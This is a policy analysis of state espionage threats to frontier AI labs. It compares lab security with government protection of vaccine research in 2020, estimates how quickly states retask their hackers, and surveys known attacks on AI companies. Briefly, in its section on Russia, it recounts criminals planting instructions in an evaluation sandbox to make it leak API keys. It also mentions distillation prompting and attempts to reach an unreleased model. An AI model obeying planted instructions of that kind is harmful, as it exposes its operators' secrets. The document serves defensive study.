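At roughly $30,000 each, the 16 chips would cost about $480,000, which is less than the roughly $600,000 the US government had seized in the Andariel ransom case by July 2024. Export controls make the chips harder to buy, but smugglers could handle a purchase as small as two servers, and a state could also rent computers abroad under a false name.

Russia wouldn't need to buy any chips. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer, which entered the list of the world's fastest machines in 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that also comes with 80 gigabytes of memory. The supercomputer could hold 99 copies of the stolen model. It could also train the example model from scratch in about a year if nothing went wrong, though the leading labs use far more computing power for their best models.

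There is no reliable public count of the AI chips in Iran or North Korea. Both almost certainly have far fewer than Russia, and neither is known to have a cluster large enough to train anything close to a frontier model. But either government could very likely get 16 chips for something it considered important.

All three states could therefore probably run one copy. Two well-configured servers could plausibly produce several thousand tokens a second, enough for a few hundred people to use the model at the same time. That would meet much of the demand in a hacking unit like Bureau 325, which reportedly had about 800 people. It would not be enough to offer the model to a whole country or to run many thousands of automated agents.

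The labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, and some may be much larger than the example. Memory needs grow in proportion to a model's size, so one with ten trillion parameters would need at least 125 of the same chips. That would still be easy for Russia, but it would be a major purchase for North Korea or Iran. A stolen model would also fall behind as the lab released better ones, and a state that could not train its own would have to steal again to keep up.

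## How governments protected vaccine developers, and what AI labs have

A state could run a stolen AI model on two servers, so a lab can do little after a theft to limit the damage. That makes prevention even more important than it was for vaccine research, which a thief still had to turn into a product. In 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments gave vaccine developers direct help against state hackers. AI labs get some government support, but seem to depend much more on their own security staff.

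### Britain

The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so it can use secret intelligence about hackers to advise the organisations they are attacking. Its *Annual Review 2020* (2020) calls support for vaccines and medicines a clear priority for that summer. The NCSC worked with universities, drug companies and the Vaccine Taskforce, which controlled decisions on research funding and vaccine purchases.

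Between September 2019 and August 2020 the NCSC handled 723 incidents, about 200 of them related to Britain's response to the coronavirus. It did not publish how many of the 200 involved states or vaccine research. In its 2021 review, the NCSC recorded 777 incidents and linked about 20% of the organisations it had helped to health care and vaccines. One case was an attempted ransomware attack on the University of Oxford that could have disrupted vaccine research.

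The pandemic's share of the work hardly changed between the two years, although the two reviews did not define the category in the same way. The first year's 28% is a share of incidents, while the second year's 20% is a share of organisations. In the first year, 230 of the almost 1,200 victims the NCSC supported, or about 19%, had coronavirus-related incidents.

The most detailed British figures are about hospitals. The health department signed a Direction that let the NCSC check the security of National Health Service (NHS) computers. The agency scanned more than a million NHS internet addresses and reported over 160 serious flaws to the hospitals concerned. It also sent the NHS 51,910 indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that defenders can search for, such as the address of a server hackers use. Officials had needed several hours to work out which indicators they could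 share, but a new tool did this in seconds.

The department could give consent on behalf of a public health service. A drug company would have had to agree to such checks itself.

### The United States

The American effort was part of Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. *Operation Warp Speed*, a history of the programme, dates its official announcement to 15 May 2020. CyberScoop's *How the government is keeping hackers from disrupting coronavirus vaccine research* reports that the security work started earlier, soon after the WHO declared a pandemic in March. The NSA and the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, began the work, and the FBI and the departments of homeland security and health also took part.

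The NSA had little experience in this field. Glenn Gerstell, its former general counsel, said the agency had never had a lead official for health, because disease had seemed less urgent than terrorism or nuclear weapons. The team it assigned came from a directorate less than a year old. An intelligence agency can evidently start protecting an unfamiliar industry within weeks if the government wants it to.

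The agencies briefed companies on threats, sometimes using classified information, and scanned the companies' internet-connected devices for weaknesses. They met daily to follow events, and CISA assigned specific staff to some of the best-known companies. When hackers attacked one company, the Department of Homeland Security sent technical details of the attack to the others. Moderna told CyberScoop that it had worked with the FBI when hackers tried to spy on it.

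Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, doubted that the research needed much protection. He told a congressional committee in July 2020 that anyone who stole trial results would only be reading them a few days before a medical journal published them. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, answered that he would share the results and the vaccine, but not how the company had developed it. Fauci was probably right about the results, but medical journals do not describe manufacturing methods in enough detail to copy. The Pentagon also feared that hackers might alter or delete trial data, which could have forced researchers to repeat months of work.

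CISA then looked for small suppliers. About 30 large companies were at the centre of Warp Speed, but each relied on others that the government had not identified. Josh Corman, an adviser to CISA, asked which lesser-known companies could stop vaccine production if hackers disrupted them, and "no one had an answer", according to The Verge's *The COVID-19 vaccines weren't hacked*.

To find these companies, Corman and his colleagues looked for products that were scarce or hard to replace, and for suppliers on which vaccine makers depended heavily. They also asked foreign partners for names, and ended up with a list of hundreds of companies, some with fewer than 100 staff. One was among the few in the world making an ingredient of the mRNA vaccines, and it employed no cyber security specialists. The list began with research organisations and later shifted to manufacturing and distribution.

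CISA offered these companies free help, but first had to convince them it wasn't a regulator. "Everybody's concerned when the government's calling," said Steve Luczynski, who led the task force. Many then accepted the help eagerly, and a few later asked CISA to check whether they had handled a suspected attack properly.

This search mainly defended against disruption, since a company that makes one ingredient may have little research worth stealing. Physical security had the same main purpose. Warp Speed's security team mapped supply chains, screened the people involved in each shipment and tracked the vaccines in transit, according to DVIDS's *Operation Warp Speed security team guards virus-fighting effort*. But knowing the suppliers also helps defend against theft, because hackers can use a poorly protected company to reach its customers.

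### Canada

CSE's Cyber Centre does work similar to the NCSC's. Within a week of the national shutdown in March 2020, it warned health organisations that states might try to steal COVID-19 research. It sent more specific advice to research organisations in May, two months before the joint accusation against Russia.

In the year to March 2021, CSE formed partnerships with more than 100 health organisations, including vaccine developers and manufacturers, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2020-2021*. It sent them over 20 alerts and helped with more than 85 incidents in the health sector, equivalent to only about 4% of the 2,206 incidents it handled across government and critical infrastructure. Throughout 2020 it also held a weekly video call where more than 100 people from the sector could ask questions.

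In January 2021 the centre began helping vaccine suppliers, warehouses, hospitals and vaccination sites control access to their networks, update their devices and protect stored data. With the Ontario police, it also developed a training course that public health officials offered to 300 vaccination sites.

CSE both collects foreign intelligence and defends networks. When its analysts saw foreign hackers preparing or carrying out attacks on Canadian health organisations, they told network defenders, who could then block the attacks. Few drug companies could have obtained such information on their own.

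### How well the help matched the attacks

Scanning was a good defence against APT29, which looked for machines with known flaws that their owners had not fixed, because a government that found those machines first could warn the owners. In the United States, however, CISA could not always find out who owned a vulnerable machine. At a congressional hearing in 2020, former homeland security official Suzanne Spaulding asked for CISA to have the power to issue administrative subpoenas, according to GovCIO Media's *Strengthening CISA Can Secure Vaccine Research, Experts Say*. In January 2021, when the first vaccines were already in use, Congress granted a limited version of this power, which lets CISA require internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable machines.

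North Korean hackers approached AstraZeneca's staff with fake job offers, which no scan would have detected. A warning about the specific campaign could help, because staff who know what the messages look like are more likely to report one. CISA official Bryan Ware said the American team had told companies about "a number" of cases in which foreign hackers were targeting them. CISA also urged the Warp Speed organisations to read IBM's report on the cold chain phishing.

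Technical indicators are easy to share, but they stop working when hackers change their tools. The July 2020 advisory deprived APT29 of two programs and presumably some time, but the group's switch to Sliver suggests that it kept access to some networks.

Public attribution did not stop the attacks either. Microsoft reported attempts by Russia's APT28 and two North Korean groups that autumn. But the NCSC also wanted the accusation to show drug companies that they had to take security more seriously. It may have had more effect on them than on Moscow, though there are no figures on how many improved their defences as a result.

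Nobody has published a comparison showing how many thefts these protections prevented. The Verge's headline that hackers didn't get the vaccines refers to disruption. No cyber attack had delayed the vaccines by July 2021, but some research may still have been stolen. Luczynski was "confident we contributed" to the lack of delays, but said his team could not take all the credit.

The known breaches show that the protection had gaps. Russian and North Korean hackers both got into some vaccine organisations' networks. The clearest theft of vaccine documents was from the European Medicines Agency, which was outside all three national programmes. This does not establish that the programmes made their members safer, because the largest developers also had their own security teams, and any that lost research had good reason to keep quiet about it.

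The help probably prevented some break-ins, because it addressed weaknesses the hackers were using. It was less suited to stopping attackers who deceived employees or used flaws nobody else knew about.

### What AI labs have in December 2026

The American government has taken several steps to protect AI companies. In September 2023 the NSA announced an AI Security Center to work with industry. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing intelligence agencies to prioritise foreign threats against the AI industry and pass timely warnings to developers. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. Officials also publish warnings, such as a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the training of one model on another's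 answers.

These documents set out aims, which is different from assigning staff to a company and scanning its network. Outsiders can't easily tell which services each lab receives, and a fuller programme could exist without the public knowing. The Warp Speed security team, for example, had worked for about six months before CyberScoop described it.

More is known about the companies' own measures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center when he was head of the NSA. The company has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it has different access rules for public and private meeting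 rooms.

Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. It says it also vets staff strictly and controls what they can access. The company reported in its stock market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

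Most of these measures deal with spies who come in person or get hired, who played little part in the vaccine cases. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services work and may still have useful contacts in government, but they can see current intelligence only if an agency shares it.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The scale rates how well a developer could prevent the theft of its model weights by hacking or physical means. A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs. Level 4 is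 meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. But in August Anthropic had described skilled insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections, adding that no frontier developer could meet the standard needed to stop them. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that a capable state could get past its defences.

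Some coverage made the finding sound worse than it was. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, wrote that both labs fell below the "required" level 3, but RAND's scale is voluntary.

State hackers also vary widely in ability. Most of the methods in the vaccine cases, such as guessing passwords and setting up fake login pages, are common among criminals too, so a lab that actually met level 3 should stop most such attempts. The SolarWinds operation, in which Russian hackers secretly altered a trusted company's software, is much closer to the attacks that levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop. The rating is therefore more worrying for defence against Russia than against the Iranian group that targeted Gilead.

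Even so, a recent break-in is a reason not to assume that the labs can stop every simpler attack. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had got into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. Companies run these so that outsiders will report flaws instead of exploiting them, so in one sense the programme worked. The break-in does not show that the researchers could have reached model weights, which a lab would normally guard more closely than its other systems. But a state can also use AI to look for flaws, and it would not report them.

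### How the two cases differ

There are far fewer leading AI labs than there were companies in the vaccine supply chain, so assigning government staff to each one would be easier. The labs also have important suppliers, including cloud providers and contractors with access to their systems. A search like Corman's could be just as useful here if it looked for small companies whose passwords would get a hacker into a lab.

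AI labs are harder to protect because they need protection for longer. Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses by January 2021, and much of the research lost its value to a thief once the vaccines were on sale and the trial results were public. An agency can run a daily meeting for a year by borrowing staff from other work. But AI labs keep producing new models worth stealing, so they would need a permanent programme with its own budget.

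In both cases, governments rely mostly on companies' consent as the legal basis for helping them. A 2015 American law also protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks with the government or each other. It was in force throughout the pandemic but expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only for a short period. Lawyers may be slower to approve sharing if they cannot rely on the protection lasting.

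Public money gave the government more influence over vaccine companies. Warp Speed, a $10 billion programme, paid to develop several of the vaccines, so those companies had a strong reason to cooperate. The leading AI labs raise most of their money from private investors. Unlike a small ingredient maker, they can also afford good security, so the case for subsidising it is weaker. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security did not match their own warnings about AI, and that the government should require them to do more. The labs can't buy intelligence about who is planning to attack them, so that may be the most useful thing a government could provide.

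Requirements could make the labs less willing to share information, however. Vaccine companies said little in public. CyberScoop contacted more than a dozen besides Moderna, and many declined to comment, did not reply or said only that security was a priority. But many of the suppliers that CISA approached became more open once they understood that the agency could not punish them. An AI lab might hesitate to report a suspected theft to a government that could respond by restricting its models, and it would not want its rivals to learn about its weaknesses.

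Anthropic has had less freedom to stay silent about cyber attacks since its shares began trading in November 2026. American rules require a listed company to tell investors about a serious cyber attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, although the attorney general can allow a delay on national security grounds. Anthropic would very probably have to disclose a theft of model weights if it detected one.

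## What targets reveal about a state's priorities and speed

AI labs may still have time to improve their defences if states take years to start hacking a newly valuable industry, but if it takes only weeks, some states have probably tried to hack the labs already. The attacks of 2020 help show how quickly states move, because the virus's genome was published on a known date and investigators have roughly dated the first attacks. But most of what outsiders know about timing and motives comes from lists of victims, which are easy to misread.

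### From victims to orders

Analysts usually have to infer what a government has asked its hackers to collect from changes in a group's victims. They look at what the new victims have in common and who in the government would want it. In late 2021, for example, after its year of targeting drug companies, Kimsuky went back to trying to steal passwords from religious groups, universities and non-governmental organisations. Mandiant saw "some indication" that the hackers wanted information about unofficial diplomatic contacts between North Korea and its neighbours, which such organisations often arrange.

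A government's needs are also evidence of its intelligence priorities. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged in *Impact of COVID-19 on cyber threats to the health sector* (2020) that foreign intelligence agencies were "almost certainly" receiving new collection requirements, because their governments lacked the information to plan a response to the pandemic. The Centre also had secret intelligence. Without it, this kind of reasoning can become circular, since someone who expects a state to want vaccine research may see that motive in any cyberattack on a doctor.

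Occasionally a state's instructions to a hacker become public. According to the US Department of Justice, a Chinese hacker, Xu Zewei, told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau in February 2020 that he had broken into a university in Texas. Three days later the officer allegedly told him to get into the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists. The university's name alone would have revealed much less about the state's priorities, because a large university does research in many fields.

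Outsiders usually know only the name of the organisation that was attacked. In September 2020, the North Korean group Andariel attacked the crop science division of a multinational company. Mandiant suggested that North Korea was worried about food production after closing its border for fear of the virus. If the company also made medicines and the public had learned only its name, many people would have counted this as an attack on COVID-19 research.

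One break-in can also serve several purposes. Barnhart and colleagues had trouble tracking Kimsuky during the pandemic because the group used the same methods and tools to collect information on both nuclear policy and vaccines. Many universities have experts on both, so neither the malware nor the victim would necessarily show which subject the hackers were after.

The use of contractors weakens the inference further. Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock, which the US Department of Justice describes as one of many "enabling" companies that hacked for the Chinese government. He allegedly acted on orders, but in 2025 American prosecutors alleged that another Chinese company, i-Soon, sometimes broke into networks on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. In such cases the target shows what the company thought it could sell. The Canadian analysts also thought criminals with links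 to governments were likely adding to official spying on the health sector.

When several of a state's hacking groups pursue the same target, it is more likely that their government has made it a priority. Barnhart and colleagues found that four North Korean groups had targeted Lee Min-bok, a defector who used to send leaflets into North Korea by balloon. The groups probably didn't all pick him by chance. One group's single attempt to break into an AI lab would be much weaker evidence that its government had made AI a priority.

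### What the public record leaves out

Visibility bias affects which attacks analysts can reason from. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested for it in *A tale of two cybers*, using 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. They argue that a company sees only some attacks and publishes only some of what it sees. Its public reports are largely advertising for its paid services, so it prefers to report on attacks with a new method, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker.

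Activists, journalists and charities can rarely afford expensive security services, so they are a good test of whether security companies' reports overlook victims who can't pay. Only 13% of the companies' reports discussed an attack on such groups, and only 4% focused on one. These figures alone prove little, because hackers might have preferred other targets.

The case of APT28, the GRU's group, is more convincing. According to the security company SecureWorks, civil society made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's 2016 phishing campaigns, second only to the military at 41%. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. Anyone who relied on those reports would have badly underestimated the GRU's interest in journalists and activists.

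Security companies also see different things. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites a team that had full access to two leading companies' paid reports and found that the companies overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0% on the hacking groups they tracked. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive hacking groups' behaviour is, warns that paid reports often contain data from a single provider. A company's ranking of the industries that hackers target therefore partly reflects who its customers are.

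Discovering a hacking attempt sometimes depends on one alert person. According to The Media Line, ClearSky learned of the attempt to hack Gilead because someone sent it a suspicious email to examine.

The record of 2020 probably overstates how important vaccine developers were to the hackers, because the developers were famous, most could pay for security, and the countries attacking them were the ones American readers worry about most. Small clinics and university departments may have suffered many attacks that nobody wrote about.

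The leading AI labs are as prominent as the vaccine developers, so a security company that caught Russian hackers inside one would have good commercial reasons to publish, though it might need the lab's permission. The labs also have large security teams, which may well notice an attack first and would have less commercial reason to publish because they have no services to advertise. Visibility bias could therefore exaggerate the attacks on vaccine developers and hide those on AI labs.

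### How quickly hackers changed targets in 2020

The retasking delay is the time between an asset becoming valuable and the first observed attack on it. For vaccine research, a reasonable starting date is 11 January 2020, when the virus's genome appeared online.

| State | First observed activity related to COVID-19 | Time from 11 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 6 January: email to China's Ministry of Emergency Management | 5 days earlier |
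| China | January: search for weaknesses in the network of a vaccine developer in Massachusetts | Under 3 weeks |
| Russia | February or March: attacks on vaccine developers | 3 to 11 weeks |
| Iran | 2 March: phishing of WHO staff | About 7 weeks |
| North Korea | August: attempts on drug companies | 29 to 33 weeks |

The Vietnamese date comes from SecurityWeek, the Chinese one from charges American prosecutors brought in July 2020, the Iranian one from Reuters and the North Korean one from The Wall Street Journal's sources. The Russian date is the vaguest. ITV News' *Russian hackers targeting coronavirus vaccine researchers, UK agency warns* (2020) gives February or March, while NCSC's *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) says only "throughout 2020". In Public Policy Forum's *A Pivotal Moment*, an official of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) also recalls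 its director telling him in February that the service was starting to see "a lot of activity".

Vietnam's negative delay shows how much the result depends on the starting date. Its hackers apparently wanted information about the outbreak, which China had announced on 31 December. Counted from then, they took six days. But Henderson and colleagues note that the group had often attacked targets in East Asia before, so the first email could have been routine.

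The other delays also depend on the starting date. The WHO doesn't make vaccines, so the genome probably had little to do with Iran's interest in its staff. Iran announced its first cases on 19 February, and the phishing began 12 days later. North Korea's known attacks came later still. If its hackers were waiting for signs that a vaccine would work, they reacted within about two to seven weeks of mid-July, when Moderna and Oxford published their first results from human trials. They may also have started in the spring without anyone noticing.

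Each measured delay is an upper bound on the true one, because other break-ins from early 2020 may still be secret, and finding an earlier attack could only shorten the delay. Xu's case shows how long such discoveries can take. A grand jury indicted him in November 2023, but the charges stayed secret until his arrest in Italy in July 2025, more than five years after he allegedly broke into the university. He arrived in the United States for trial in April 2026, according to the US Department of Justice.

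The upper bound on a state's delay holds only if the observed attack was aimed at the asset. If Vietnam's first email was routine, for example, Vietnam's true delay was longer than the table shows.

The delays could be this short because the hackers already had most of what they needed. APT29 used a two-year-old program. Charming Kitten reused web domains from earlier attacks, and Zinc's fake job offers resembled those North Korean hackers were already sending to defence companies. Even the North Korean unit that wrote new malware for the task mostly adapted what it had. Mandiant traced three of the unit's new programs to an existing one and saw the hackers use them alongside Kimsuky's usual tools.

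The hackers still had to choose victims and write messages that the victims would believe. Governments unintentionally helped them choose. On 23 March Canada announced funding for vaccine research and named companies and institutes that would receive it. A CSIS analyst told the Public Policy Forum that he had seen hostile activity "in late March accelerating through April". The timing may be a coincidence, because CSIS had been worried since February. But a public list of funded researchers is a convenient list of targets, and hackers can find the names of the leading AI labs in newspapers.

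A group can act quickly only with methods it already has. The SolarWinds operation took months to prepare, and stealing well-guarded model weights might take as long. The 2020 delays are therefore a better guide to how soon a state would start trying to break into a lab than to how soon it would succeed.

### When the clock would start for AI

AI has no clear starting date equivalent to 11 January 2020. One possibility is September 2017, when Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Another is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and showed governments what such models could do. The date could also be later, because a state might not value a lab's model until that model could do something the state badly needed, and do it better than any freely available model.

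The choice of starting event makes a large difference. If it is ChatGPT's release, a state that reacted as slowly as North Korea seems to have done in 2020 would have begun attacking AI labs by about July 2023. If it is the release of a model in 2026, an equally slow state might not have begun yet.

Some spies were probably interested in AI well before ChatGPT. When René Ouellette of CSIS spoke about the agency's work in the pandemic, he said that a foreign government seeking AI for its military would "come after advanced AI researchers working in places like downtown Toronto". He described such spying as the normal way to get the technology, though he gave no example and may have been thinking mainly of China.

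The value of AI has also risen gradually, with a jump whenever a lab releases a much better model. A government may have asked for general reports on AI in 2018, for a lab's research plans in 2023 and for model weights only recently. Each request would then have its own delay. The earliest attack on a lab might reveal little about the later ones, particularly if the hackers only wanted information about its users.

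Even with these uncertainties, the table gives reason to doubt that a state would want a lab's models for several years without trying to get them. The slowest of the five took less than eight months. But the pandemic was an emergency, and officials under less pressure may take longer to change their hackers' orders.

### What silence proves

If a state were attacking AI labs, the public might not hear of it. The less likely such attacks are to become public, the less a lack of public reports should reassure anyone. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. The numbers in the following example are invented.

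Suppose that before checking the news, someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain state is attacking AI labs. Suppose also that if it is, it has run three separate campaigns, each with a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that all three stay secret is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the state is not attacking, the chance of seeing no reports is 100%, ignoring false reports.

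It may be easier to imagine 1,000 such situations. In 600 of them the state is attacking, and in the other 400 it isn't.

| | 20% chance that each campaign becomes public | 70% chance that each campaign becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| State attacking, no public report | 307 | 16 |
| State not attacking, no public report | 400 | 400 |
| Chance of an attack, given silence | 307 ÷ 707 = 43% | 16 ÷ 416 = 4% |

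The general formula, with *p* for the original estimate, *q* for the chance that each campaign becomes public and *n* for the number of campaigns, is

*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

A lack of public reports nearly rules out an attack if attacks are very likely to be made public. If that chance is low, the lack of reports only lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 60% to 43%, and it would still be sensible to prepare for one.

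The calculation assumes that the campaigns become public independently of each other, which is doubtful. A lab that keeps quiet about one break-in will probably keep quiet about the next. In the extreme case, where either all three become public or none does, silence lowers the estimate only to 55% if the chance of publication is 20%, and to 31% if it is 70%. It is easy to read too much into silence if the same few people decide what to disclose.

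Vaccine research in 2020 was closer to the 70% case. CSIS, which normally briefs only officials with security clearance, telephoned companies and universities, held webinars for 100 to 200 people and put a recording on YouTube. Some of the companies then told CSIS about suspicious activity they had noticed. Governments accused Russia by name, Microsoft disclosed attacks on its customers, and journalists were looking for more attacks. When a campaign targeted nine organisations, people at any of them could also notice it and tell someone.

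Usually the public learned only that an attack had happened. Insurance Business' *State-sponsored hackers target COVID-19 vaccine research centres in Canada, US, UK* reports that when CBC News asked which Canadian facilities the Russian hackers had targeted and whether any attempt had worked, CSE said it typically could not discuss specific incidents. If there were no public reports of some other country hacking vaccine research in 2020, that would therefore be fairly good evidence that it had made no large attempt. But a lack of reports about stolen files is weak evidence that nobody stole any.

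Break-ins at AI labs are probably less likely to become public, because there are few labs and they can investigate without outside help. The chance of this also depends on the attacker. Iranian hackers tend to set up fake login pages on the open internet, where researchers can find them even if the lab says nothing. Russia's SVR can stay inside a network undetected for months, as it did in the SolarWinds operation. Google's statement that it has seen no direct attacks by state groups on frontier models is therefore stronger evidence against Iranian attacks than against Russian ones.

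### Interest and priority

A state may be interested in any target that takes little effort to attack. Its priorities show more clearly in what it gives up for an attack, such as its best hackers' time, a software flaw that nobody else knows about, or work on other targets.

By this standard, APT28's password guessing showed little more than interest in vaccine research, because it took little effort. North Korea committed more. Mandiant took the cooperation between North Korean hacking groups as some indication that the regime had given the effort significant resources and priority. But one of the country's groups, Kimsuky, also kept up its usual spying, so the regime did not give that up to pursue a vaccine.

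Stealing cryptocurrency now gives North Korean hackers a very profitable alternative to attacking an AI lab. On about 29 October 2026 hackers robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that specialises in such thefts. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the loss at over $6.3 billion, of which the authorities and companies had frozen about $3 billion within days. It also cites the analysis company Chainalysis, which attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, so the Binance theft makes up nearly half. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites an analyst at TRM Labs, another such company, who said that North Korea had taken about as much in one evening as in the previous six years.

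North Korea has a strong financial reason to keep these hackers stealing cryptocurrency. RSIS's *Mapping North Korean Cyber Strategies* (2022) describes how sanctions and the pandemic had already increased the pressure on hacking units to earn money. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* notes repeated warnings from American agencies that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons. By Chainalysis's count, the average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. A few enormous thefts raise that average, but a team that switched to stealing AI research would still give up a lot of money.

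North Korean hackers who can break into a cryptocurrency exchange through its technical staff would also be among the country's best candidates for getting into an AI lab. TraderTraitor sends its messages mainly to system administrators and software developers. Investigators think the Binance hackers got in through a software engineer's laptop, and hackers commonly reach such engineers through fake job interviews, where they persuade the engineer to install malicious code.

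It is less certain how directly the two tasks compete. Barnhart and colleagues found that North Korean hackers quickly switch between unrelated tasks, such as ransomware, nuclear espionage and cryptocurrency theft. This suggests that the regime could move hackers onto AI labs, but would have to take them from other work. But TraderTraitor may consist of people who used to rob banks for the regime, which would mean it has specialised in stealing money for years. Kimsuky and Andariel steal money mainly to cover their own costs, so the regime could assign one of them to steal an AI lab's research and lose very little income.

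The most skilled hackers may also have more time than the size of their thefts suggests. Michael Barnhart, who now works at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then take on most of the remaining work and risk.

The public record probably overstates the share of North Korean hacking that is about money. Recorded Future (2023) analysed 273 attacks attributed to North Korea and found that they were overwhelmingly espionage and financial theft. Cryptocurrency theft is hard to hide, because the victim's money disappears and anyone can follow the transfers on a public ledger. Victims of espionage may not notice it, because copying a file leaves the original in place. North Korean hackers may therefore be spying far more than the record shows, including on AI labs.

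The scale of the Binance theft may persuade North Korea to assign even more hackers to stealing cryptocurrency, or the money may relieve the pressure to earn and free some hackers for other work. If TraderTraitor spent months inside an AI lab that held no cryptocurrency and offered no route to a company that did, that would be strong evidence that North Korea had made AI a priority. A few phishing emails from Kimsuky would show only that North Korea had some interest in AI.

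## What is known of state attacks on AI companies

Public reports up to December 2026 describe far more Chinese activity against AI developers than Russian, North Korean or Iranian activity. Hackers from the last three countries appear mostly as users of AI models. The cases that connect them to a leading lab are either indirect or not clearly linked to a government.

### What Google could see

Google is well placed to notice attacks on AI labs. It develops a frontier model, Gemini, runs one of the world's largest email services and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks.

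Google's statement is narrower than it sounds. A "direct attack" on a model may not include phishing a lab's employees, applying for a job there or breaking into one of its contractors. The statement also leaves out groups that Google doesn't track. Google knows much more about its own systems than about those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have to hire Google's Mandiant or share their findings for Google to learn of an attack.

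Google can also take a long time to discover a break-in. According to CyberScoop, Google found a Chinese group called UNC6508 in late 2025 and traced its first known break-in, at a North American organisation, to September 2023. If hackers entered an AI lab in 2025 and stay hidden as long, Google may not find out until 2027.

Google also gave one reason a thief might not bother to break in: any customer can try to copy a model's abilities through distillation. The attempts Google saw came from private companies and researchers around the world. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google did not say which countries the companies were in, so some could be Russian.

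Google Threat Intelligence Group published a more worrying assessment in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that both state espionage groups and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June 2026. The targets went "beyond AI labs" to government, military and health organisations that use AI, which implies that someone attacked the labs too. But the only state group the article names in this connection is UNC6508, which targeted academic, medical and military research institutions. States may have attacked the institutions while criminals attacked the labs.

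Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, similarly writes that the attackers wanted models, source code, prompts and research for espionage or extortion, or computing power for their own use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report was mainly about hackers' use of AI agents.

### Russia

There is no widely reported case of a Russian intelligence service breaking into a frontier AI developer. The suspected Russian hackers who stole a drone's AI vision software took it from a drone supplier. That theft and the surveillance of Palantir's staff both seem to have been about the war in Ukraine.

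Anthropic describes a group of Russian-speaking criminals that used to steal data from hotel-booking and financial technology companies and demand money for it. In 2026 the group turned to the AI industry, starting with a company that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The hackers slipped instructions into the sandbox that made it output the passwords stored there, including API keys, which let a program use a developer's model at the key owner's expense.

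The hackers then used similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked. Anthropic said that the stolen keys belonged to its customers and that the group never got into Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic considered the group financially motivated and did not link it to any government, but Russian intelligence has worked with criminals before. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two criminal hackers over the theft of Yahoo accounts. An intelligence service could also plausibly buy access to an unreleased model, but so could other criminals. The case is good evidence that hackers value such access, but weak evidence that the Russian state is trying to get it.

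Some Russians doing sensitive work already use foreign models without stealing them. Anthropic found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of these customers was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with the Russian defence ministry. The operator presumably thought a Chinese model was answering, but the requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database to an American company. A ministry that learned of this might well insist on running models on its own computers. It could use a freely available Chinese model, though the best of these are some months behind the leading American ones.

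### North Korea

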